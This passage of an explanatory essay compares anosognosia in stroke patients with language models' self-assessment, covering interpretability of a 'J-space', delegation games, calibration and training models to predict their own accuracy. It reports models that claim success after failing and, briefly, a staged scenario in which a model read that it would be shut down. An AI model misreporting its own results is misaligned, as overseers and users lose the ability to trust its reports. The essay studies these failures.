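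### Knowledge that doesn't reach the report

Some patients who deny their paralysis seem to know about it in a way that affects their behaviour. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes a 2007 experiment by Nardone and colleagues in which patients with anosognosia responded to targets while distracting words appeared. They were slower than healthy people when the words were about paralysis, but not when the words were neutral. This is suggestive, though such words might slow anyone who had recently been in hospital hearing about paralysis.

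What patients say about particular tasks can also suggest hidden awareness. According to Beccherle and colleagues, a patient may claim they can wash a spoon with both hands but say that a butcher's knife would be difficult. Another may claim they can walk, then stop claiming it when faced with a flight of stairs. Langer and Bogousslavsky caution that some patients show no such awareness.

If a patient can know something without being able to report it, the brain must be able to use information that doesn't reach speech. The best evidence that language models can do this comes from the full study behind Anthropic's summary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find out which of a model's internal patterns it can put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations would affect the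 final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in this layer)

J is a Jacobian matrix, a large table of numbers. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word the model can produce. Averaging over many texts picks out patterns that generally make the model more likely to say a word, rather than only in one text. The J-space is the part of the activations that a few of these patterns, usually 25 at most, can account for. It makes up less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

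In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby".

They then checked whether patterns outside the J-space could change the answer just as well. They recorded the model's full pattern for each concept and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest at the same strength did so in 5%. When the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, swapping the rest no longer had an effect.

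Another experiment shows a model using information that isn't in the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 text with lines of similar length and set it one of three tasks. In each case, they also replaced any numbers in the forties in the J-space with the corresponding numbers in the sixties. These are the results for one passage:

| Task | Numbers visible through the lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
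|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks in about the right place | No change |
| Say how long the lines are | At 20 places in the text | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 places | "F" | "S" |

The model must have tracked the line length to break the lines correctly, but it used the J-space only when it had to state the length or work something out from it. The results were similar across 11 passages.

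Gurnee and colleagues compare this to blindsight, in which people with brain damage can guess where an object is while reporting that they saw nothing. The comparison is imperfect because the model could report the line length when asked, much as a driver who changes gear without thinking can still say which gear the car is in. Patients with anosognosia don't become aware of their paralysis when asked about it. Models that gave wrong answers about their precision or denied injected concepts, even when researchers asked directly, resemble these patients more closely.

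The study's term for the J-space, "global workspace", comes from a theory of how the brain makes information available for speech and reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several close similarities between the J-space and the brain's workspace. But the lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss a state for which the model has no convenient word. Its results are also mostly noise in the first third of the network.

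The study also didn't test whether models know how good they are at a task, but two of its observations are relevant. When Claude read a program with a bug that nobody had mentioned, the lens showed "ERROR". When Claude was told not to think about something and failed, "damn" sometimes appeared alongside the forbidden concept. This suggests that the model registers some of its own failures, but not that it uses this information when it says how well it did. A model that wrote a faulty program and reported success while the lens showed "ERROR" would be much more like a patient with hidden awareness.

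So models, like patients, can have knowledge that doesn't reach their reports, and the evidence about the mechanism is better for models than what doctors have for patients. But this is only a possibility in any given case, because a model that wrongly reports success may have no information that it failed.

### Awareness of one deficit but not another

A patient's unawareness can be limited to one limb or one kind of deficit. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018) describes patients who know that they have lost feeling on one side of the body but don't know that the side is paralysed.

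The location of the damage partly explains this. Unawareness of paralysis often follows damage to regions that monitor movement, whereas unawareness of lost feeling has been linked to damage in the putamen, a structure deep in the brain that helps process sensation. If the brain monitors different functions in different places, a stroke can disrupt one kind of awareness and spare another.

Two patients who deny the same paralysis may do so for different reasons. On Bisiach's scale, a patient who claims to have just clapped has more severe anosognosia than one who tries to clap and then admits being unable to. Bottini and colleagues suggest that these may be separate faults. On this account, the first patient has lost the ability to monitor the movement, while the second was relying on a memory of being able to clap. They mention a rival theory, in which a single process of weighing predictions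 against evidence explains the differences. On either theory, clinicians would need to test awareness of each deficit separately, because awareness of one doesn't reliably predict awareness of another.

Nobody has found separate monitors for subjects such as history and programming in a language model. But a model's self-assessments could still be more accurate in some areas than in others, perhaps because training provided more useful feedback there.

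Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this without asking models how confident they were. In the Delegate Game, a model tried to maximize its team's correct answers by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate whose earlier results it had seen. Ackerman had already given the model the same questions in an ordinary test, and could therefore check whether it handed over the ones it had got wrong.

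Many of the 17 models did this to some extent, even after Ackerman allowed for clues such as a question's topic and length. But the effect was weak. The correlation between answering a question correctly in the ordinary test and choosing to answer it in the game never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Few models showed a clear effect on all four question sets, which covered science and general knowledge in both multiple-choice and short-answer form.

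*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Ackerman's earlier interim report, found that 8 of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short-answer factual questions. Much of this gap came from how readily the models delegated and how often they changed their answers between the test and the game, so it is not clear evidence of the uneven awareness seen in patients. A more direct measure, the correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results, showed some self-knowledge in most models on every question set.

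In the later paper, neither the subject nor the answer format made a statistically significant difference. With effects this small, a model's result can easily be significant on one set and not on another by chance. The format of a task therefore affects how much a model benefits from accurate self-assessment, but it may not affect how accurate that self-assessment is.

A clearer split appeared between anticipating an answer and judging whether it will be right. In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman showed a model a question it had answered before, said that its answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one. The model couldn't see its old answer, so it had to work out what it would have said. For comparison, Ackerman sometimes said only that the answer had been "lost in transmission". Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong than when told the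 answer had been lost. But the models that did best were not always the ones that delegated well, so the two seem to be separate skills.

Evaluators should therefore test each ability separately, as clinicians do, and also each kind of self-assessment, because the results vary. Clinicians have a further reason for testing abilities separately, which is the anatomy of the brain.

### The direction of the error

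Anosognosia by definition involves overestimating oneself. People can also underestimate themselves. In what Langer and Bogousslavsky call hysterical paralysis, someone without a brain lesion believes that a healthy limb is paralysed. That person is unaware of an ability rather than a disability, and gets a different diagnosis.

The questionnaire that compares a patient's ratings with a caregiver's could measure errors in both directions. In the version Formica and colleagues used, the difference between the two totals can range from −36 to 36. Their patient, a woman whose right side was paralysed, scored 18, well above the cut-off of 6.2. A score of −18 would mean her ratings were just as inaccurate, but nobody would call that anosognosia.

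Losing an ability also makes overestimating it likely. But most new models haven't lost abilities, and no diagnosis limits which of their mistakes researchers study. Variengien found that recent models have underestimated their general level of ability.

Models also err in both directions when they have to act on their confidence. In Ackerman's interim report, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too many questions to a teammate, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too few. The pattern was much the same when the models had no teammate but could skip questions. We therefore can't assume that a model's mistakes about itself will be overestimates, and a model that always predicted that it would fail would get the best possible score on a test that penalised only overconfidence.

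### Two models with the same average error

Even a test that measures errors in both directions can miss an important difference. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks and each passes 50. Model A gives every task an 80% chance of success. Model B gives 90% to the tasks it will pass and 70% to those it will fail, so its average estimate is also 80%:

(50 × 90% + 50 × 70%) ÷ 100 = 80%

| | Model A | Model B |
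|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks passed | 50% | 50% |
| Overestimate | 30 points | 30 points |
| Calibration error | 30 points | 40 points |
| Chance that a passed task gets a higher estimate than a failed one (ties count as half) | 50% | 100% |

Both models' ratings average 30 points above their success rates, but only model B's ratings are higher for its successes than for its failures. Model B still has a larger calibration error than model A. It succeeds at every task it rates at 90%, a gap of 10 points, and fails at every task it rates at 70%, a gap of 70, so its average gap is 40.

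The difference matters to users. Suppose a correct result earns $1 and a wrong one loses $1. If a user gives each model every task for which its estimated chance of passing is above 50%, both models get all 100 tasks and break even. If the user raises the threshold to 80%, model A gets no tasks, while model B gets the 50 it can do and earns $50.

Subtracting 30 points from each of model A's estimates would make them perfectly calibrated but no more useful. Adding 10 points to model B's high estimates and subtracting 70 from its low ones would make them perfect.

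Tests based on choices can also miss the information model B has about its own accuracy. If it played the Delegate Game and answered every question it rated above 50%, it would never delegate, and its choices would match model A's. Ackerman found that some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and thinks this may explain GPT-5's weak results.

Two patients can likewise have the same discrepancy score for different reasons. One might say that every action is easy, while the other puts the actions in the right order of difficulty but rates each one as easier than it is. The errand choice test, in which patients say which of two tasks would be easier, is better at telling these patients apart. That could be one reason some people do badly on only one of the tests.

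### Whether denial protects against distress

In the 1950s, Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued that patients deny their paralysis because they can't bear to acknowledge it. They asked relatives and close associates what the patients were like before the illness. According to Formica and colleagues, patients with anosognosia had more often coped with problems by denying them than patients who knew about their deficits. Weinstein and Kahn also described the patients with anosognosia as perfectionists who saw illness as weakness. This explanation dominated the field for more than three decades.

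The evidence from relatives is open to doubt, because people who have just watched someone deny being paralysed may remember earlier examples of denial more easily. There are also objections to the theory that denial protects patients. Patients may deny paralysis while admitting to other illnesses, and the denial often fades within weeks even if the paralysis remains. Some studies have also found depression equally common in patients with and without anosognosia, although it should be less common in those with anosognosia if denial protected them.

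The most common objection is that a paralysed right side should be as upsetting as a paralysed left side, yet patients deny it less often. One review that Langer and Bogousslavsky cite gives rates of 28% to 85% after right-hemisphere strokes and 0% to 17% after left-hemisphere ones. But as Gainotti notes, interviews may have missed many cases after left-hemisphere strokes, which weakens this argument.

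Other evidence suggests that emotion does play some part. Beccherle and colleagues describe an experiment in which a doctor told a patient with anosognosia that an injection would paralyse his left arm for a few minutes. The syringe contained only salt water, but afterwards the patient said that the arm "seemed to want to do nothing". The same trick didn't work on his healthy right arm, so he wasn't simply agreeing with the doctor. Perhaps he could admit to the paralysis once it had a harmless and temporary explanation. But this was only one patient, and the doctor may just have drawn his attention to the arm.

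In another experiment, telling patients that they were doing badly on a task improved their awareness of their paralysis, while praise had no effect. This also shows that emotion can influence awareness, but if denial is a defence against distress, we might expect criticism to strengthen it. Many researchers now think that emotional and neurological causes can work together.

Whatever its role in patients, this explanation requires someone who can feel distress and whose distress is eased by denial. A model can behave similarly without either. Suppose training awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so training favours guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same model facing the same question averages 0.3 −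 0.7 = −0.4 points by guessing, so training favours admitting ignorance.

Raters who prefer confident-sounding answers could have a similar effect. A model that never hands a question to a better teammate may only have learned to answer whatever it is asked, though this can look like pride.

The benefit also comes at a different time. If denial protects a patient, it does so each time she denies being paralysed. A model is rewarded only during training. That training changes its weights, so the model continues to report success in ordinary use, even though it gets nothing for doing so.

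Clinicians look for signs that a patient is defending against an unwelcome truth. The criteria described in *To Know or Not to Know* include becoming anxious or angry when someone mentions the problem, and arguing against the evidence. These signs are much less informative in a model. Sturgeon and colleagues could make a model defend mistaken claims far more often just by training it more thoroughly to play a character who believed them.

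The Jacobian lens sometimes shows words such as "threat" and "survival", as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read, in a staged scenario, that an executive planned to shut it down. These words don't establish the emotional explanation, because they also describe the situation, and any model that understood the emails might represent them. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model used less emotional language about imagined people as well as about itself, so the J-space isn't reserved for anything like the model's own feelings.

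None of this shows that models can't be distressed, and Anthropic leaves open whether Claude feels anything. But distress isn't needed to explain why a model claims success after failing. Its developers can also check how they scored such claims in training much more easily than they can find out what the model feels.

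## Whether clinical remedies and recovery carry over to models

A patient who denies that she is paralysed is more likely to fall and less likely to take part in therapy, so clinicians have looked for ways to make such patients aware of their condition. Many also become aware without treatment. A treatment that works by reviving an ability in the patient can't work the same way on a language model that never had that ability. Showing a model its mistakes, giving it time or training it therefore may not make its self-assessment accurate.

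### Patients who watch themselves on video

The treatment with the most striking results, showing patients a video of themselves, began with a case that Fotopoulou and colleagues reported in 2009. The patient, LM, was a 76-year-old woman whose stroke had paralysed her left side. According to *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014), she believed that she could walk and clap her hands, and falsely remembered washing and dressing herself without help. The researchers filmed her answering questions about her paralysis and then showed her a 90-second clip. She said that she hadn't been very realistic and that the video had changed her mind. Four weeks later, she was still aware of the paralysis.

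The patient's scores on memory and reasoning tests stayed the same, but her depression score rose. This suggests that she had taken in the news, because just learning which answer the examiner wanted would probably not have made her sad.

LM had already looked at her motionless arm on her right side, where she could attend to it, and had still denied the paralysis. The video differed in that it showed her as another person would see her, and she watched it when she wasn't trying to move. The timing could matter if a patient's intention to move overrides what she sees, as the rubber-hand experiment suggests, but one case can't show which difference helped.

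Besharati (2015) describes two more patients in *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke*. One of them, ED, watched clips of herself trying to move her arm and later her leg. An examiner scored her unawareness of each limb's paralysis from 0 (fully aware) to 10:

| | Score before the video | Score after the video |
|---|---|---|
| First arm video | 8 | 4.5 |
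| Second arm video, five days later | Back to its earlier level | 1 |
| First leg video, day 41 after the stroke | Still high | 4 |
| Second leg video, day 42 | 6 | 4 |
| Third leg video, day 57 | 5 | 1 |

Each video helped, but the effect wore off at least partly between sessions. The arm videos did not improve ED's awareness of her leg. She maintained that she could get out of bed but said "they put bars on to stop me". By day 58 she was aware of both deficits, and she still was on day 82. However, many patients recover within that time without treatment.

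The other patient, FG, is better evidence because he had denied his paralysis for more than two months with no sign of change. He watched a single two-minute clip of himself claiming to have reached for the examiner's hand. When asked afterwards whether he could lift his left leg, he said, "Yes, I can, but in the video the leg did not move." Kirsch and colleagues found the same gap between noticing a failure and concluding that one can't do the task. FG's ratings of his ability to do two-handed tasks began to fall that day, but the change became statistically significant only two weeks later. By then, 8 of his answers in a 23-question interview showed unawareness, down from 20.

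Allum, Whittaker and Green (2024), in *Knowing and not knowing*, describe a man in his fifties who also improved dramatically after watching himself, but whose unawareness came back.

These four people are the only patients treated with video in the nine studies covered by Kim, Park and Kim's (2025) *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*. The studies include 24 patients in total, and none is a randomised trial. Clinicians are also more likely to write up a dramatic recovery than a case in which video had no effect. Kim and colleagues conclude that video and practice at analysing one's failed movements have longer-lasting effects than treatments designed for neglect. Gainotti favours the same two methods, but bases this on their review, so the endorsement adds no new evidence. Video can apparently start a recovery in some patients, though the recovery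 may take several sessions and may not last.

### Chatbots after a bad performance

Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared how people and four chatbots judged their own performance on tasks that included answering trivia questions, predicting football results and identifying hand-drawn sketches. According to Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025), both groups overestimated how well they would do. Afterwards, the people lowered their estimates. In Cash's example, someone expects 18 correct answers, gets 15 and then guesses about 16. The chatbots, if anything, became more confident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average and then estimated its score at 14.4.

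Newer models have long since replaced all four. The experiment also differs from the video treatment, in which LM saw her arm fail to move. It asked participants how well they thought they had done, which only makes sense if they didn't already know their scores, so it tested what they had noticed during the task. A person who struggled with a sketch can remember struggling, but a chatbot looking back over the conversation has a list of guesses, and the wrong ones may look no different from the right ones.

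The contractor experiment by Barkan and colleagues is a closer match because the models were told when they had failed. This feedback made some models less overconfident, but it made none of them accurate. As the results accumulated, several of the smaller models got worse at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

Two tests from 2026 also found problems, although neither repeats Cash's experiment. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) had eight models judge their own progress while carrying out physical tasks. In one example, a model that had to clean a stain with a mop and then sit down dropped the mop while the stain was still there. This was a step backwards, but the model reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed.

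*Nudgeability* (2026) gave reasoning models the option of handing a problem to a tool. In 17 of 18 experiments with open models, the models were more likely to hand over problems they would have failed than problems they would have solved, but the median difference was only 5.6 percentage points. Even when the help was free and always correct, they answered between 19% and 96% of problems themselves, depending mostly on the type of question. Inserting a sentence expressing doubt into a model's reasoning led it to hand over more problems than inserting one expressing confidence.

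So a model can respond to doubt without knowing which problems warrant it. Showing a model its failures may act much like inserting the sentence, making the model more cautious about everything. This seems to be mostly what happened with Barkan and colleagues' more successful contractors.

### Why a video can convince a patient

A video of a motionless arm is convincing only to someone who knows what a moving arm looks like. FG clearly knew. Half an hour after watching himself, he watched another paralysed man try to reach the examiner's hand. When asked whether the man had reached it, FG said, "No, it is impossible." He also rated the other man's abilities lower than his own, though both had the same paralysis. His mistake was in applying his knowledge of normal movement to himself.

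Besharati cites a 1996 report in which three patients with anosognosia watched a student pretend to be paralysed, and two of them denied the student's paralysis as well as their own. If video works by letting patients compare what they see with an intact idea of movement, it should work less well for patients like these two.

A language model may have no such standard for its own normal output. That may be why seeing their own writing didn't help the quantized models that Izawa and colleagues tested, and why even a trained model needed text from other versions for comparison. Anyone can see that an arm hasn't moved, but recognizing a slightly worse paragraph as evidence of damage requires knowing how the model used to write.

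Some failures are much easier to recognise, such as a program that crashes or a proof whose last line contradicts its first. Models have learned from their training text what working programs and valid proofs look like, so they have a standard for judging these failures, and reviewing their own work could help. They would still have to conclude something about their next attempt, which is where FG hesitated and the contractors fell short.

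LM's experience also suggests separating the review from the attempt. Developers could show a model its finished work in a new conversation, without the plan that led to it. This might lower the model's confidence, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were less confident in an answer when it appeared as part of the user's message. But it would remedy poor self-assessment only if confidence fell more for bad work than for good work.

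### Recovery over time

Among the stroke patients whom Vocat and colleagues examined, clear unawareness fell from 32% at three days to 5% at six months. Besharati and colleagues cite reviews which found that about 30% of patients with anosognosia stay unaware beyond the acute stage. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the 5% is a share of all the patients examined at six months and the 30% is a share of those who were unaware to begin with. The rate that Vocat and colleagues found was 56% of its three-day level at one week and 16% of that level at six months, so 30% falls between the two.

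Unawareness that lasted to the second examination, about a week after the stroke, was associated with damage beyond the insula, including in the premotor cortex and the hippocampus. Patients may recover partly by remembering what happened when they tried to move, which hippocampal damage would make harder. ED remembered her earlier video sessions, and described how she had realised that her arm was paralysed and how she had felt about it.

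Patients' awareness of their deficits doesn't always improve with time. *Assessing Anosognosia in Apraxia of Common Tool-Use With the VATA-NAT* tested patients twice during rehabilitation for unawareness of problems with movement, language and everyday tool use. All three kinds of unawareness were more common at the second test. Patients may have noticed that they were getting better and overestimated how much. Their therapists' encouragement may also have contributed, much as raters who prefer confident answers can make a model overconfident.

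### What a model keeps from its failures

A model with fixed weights doesn't recover in this way. A contractor model loses whatever it learns over nine jobs when the next conversation starts, whereas ED could retain what she learned from one video session to the next.

Memory software carries notes over to later conversations. Barkan and colleagues mention a related method by Fang and colleagues, who put a summary of a model's past successes and failures into the prompt to improve its calibration. Such a summary gives a model something like the track record that a patient builds up by using her arm.

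The value of the record depends on its source. A program that saves test results will give the model accurate information about its past work. But if the record contains the model's own reports, it may include a false claim of success, which the model may treat as evidence the next time it faces a similar task. Similarly, LM's false memories of washing and dressing herself could have supported her belief that she wasn't paralysed.

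Notes can also go out of date. Suppose a company saves accurate records of a model's work, then switches to a cheaper, weaker model that is given the same notes. The new model might predict success on tasks that only the old one could do. Its overconfidence would come from a record that used to be true of the product. This is closer to the patient's situation than most overconfidence in models.

Further training can make a lasting change for every user because it alters the weights. But to assess itself better, a model needs training that compares its estimates with its results. More training alone doesn't guarantee improvement, just as patients don't always become more aware during rehabilitation.

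### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried this kind of training in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They gave ten small open models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and trained them to predict, before answering each question, how well they would do on it. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step. Yax and colleagues then tested the models on topics left out of the training.

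Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Some of the gain may come from the change in method, because the models wrote the first estimates as numbers, while the later ones came from a linear probe on their activations. The training also left the networks unable to answer the questions themselves, so Yax and colleagues had in effect turned a copy of each model into a separate assessor of the original.

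They next investigated what the assessors had learned. They measured accuracy as the probability that the original model gave to the right answer. They also measured how consistently it would choose the same answer, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities ÷ logarithm of the number of options)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 when the model gives every option the same probability, and 1 when it puts all the probability on one of them. Here are three invented questions on which A is the right answer:

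| Probability of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

An assessor will give the first question a high estimate and the second a very low one if it tracks accuracy, but will give both the same high estimate if it tracks consistency.

The assessors' estimates tracked accuracy more closely when questions resembled their training data, and consistency more closely when they didn't. In arithmetic, where the test questions were much like the training questions, the estimates for Qwen3.5 9B had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were new, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. Assessors trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine.

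On questions similar to the training data, the assessors had learned something like the model's track record, which an outsider could also learn by watching a model answer thousands of arithmetic questions. On less similar questions they had no such record, and relied on how settled the model's answer was.

This is why an assessor can miss an error that the model repeats confidently. Suppose a model has read the wrong date for a battle so often that it gives that date every time. Its answers are as consistent as they would be if the date were right, so an assessor that tracks consistency gives a high estimate of accuracy. Asking the model the same question 50 times won't reveal the error either. On medical questions, the assessor for Qwen3.5 9B greatly overestimated accuracy on many that the model reliably got wrong, and it never gave an estimate below the 25% expected from guessing.

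People may have the same limitation. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people's confidence in their perceptual judgements depended more on how consistent those judgements were than on how accurate they were. If so, both people and models can miss an error of this kind even when their monitoring works. They would need outside evidence to notice it, such as a reference book or, in FG's case, a video.

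Consistency is still a useful guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two in medicine. When a model knows a subject well, most of the answers it gives consistently are right. Training made these ten models' self-assessment accurate only on material close to what they had practised. Larger models might learn a more general kind of self-assessment, and the experiment didn't cover long tasks such as fixing a program.

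The two patients who were shown videos didn't regain a general ability to recognize their deficits either. ED needed separate videos for her leg, and FG improved more clearly on tasks that used his arm. Besharati suggests that patients in hospital get fewer chances to try walking than to try using their hands, and that the loss of walking may be harder to accept. The first explanation also applies to models, which have little evidence about tasks they haven't tried. The second applies less easily, because it assumes that the truth is distressing.

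### Building self-assessment or restoring it

LM gave up her false belief after watching 90 seconds of video. Yax and colleagues trained each assessor for roughly 80,000 to 100,000 steps, but it still learned to judge its accuracy only on familiar kinds of question. Much of this difference makes sense if LM already knew what paralysis was and only had to recognise it in herself, while the models had to learn from scratch how their answers related to the truth.

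For most models, then, developers have to build self-assessment. The word "restore" is misleading because it implies that the ability is already there and that a good enough reminder will bring it back. They have to supply the evidence by comparing a model's estimates with its results on many kinds of task. They also have to test the self-assessment on tasks unlike those used in training, and retest it whenever they change the model, because a new version may succeed and fail at different things.

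"Restore" is the right word if an earlier version of the same model did better. Developers could reasonably try to restore the calibration that models often lose in post-training, although that calibration was never a view of their own abilities. A clearer case would be a model that predicted its own success accurately until someone quantized it. Developers could retrain its predictions to match its reduced abilities, as clinicians try to do with patients. They could also restore both the abilities and the accurate predictions by reloading the saved original weights, which no clinician can do for a patient.
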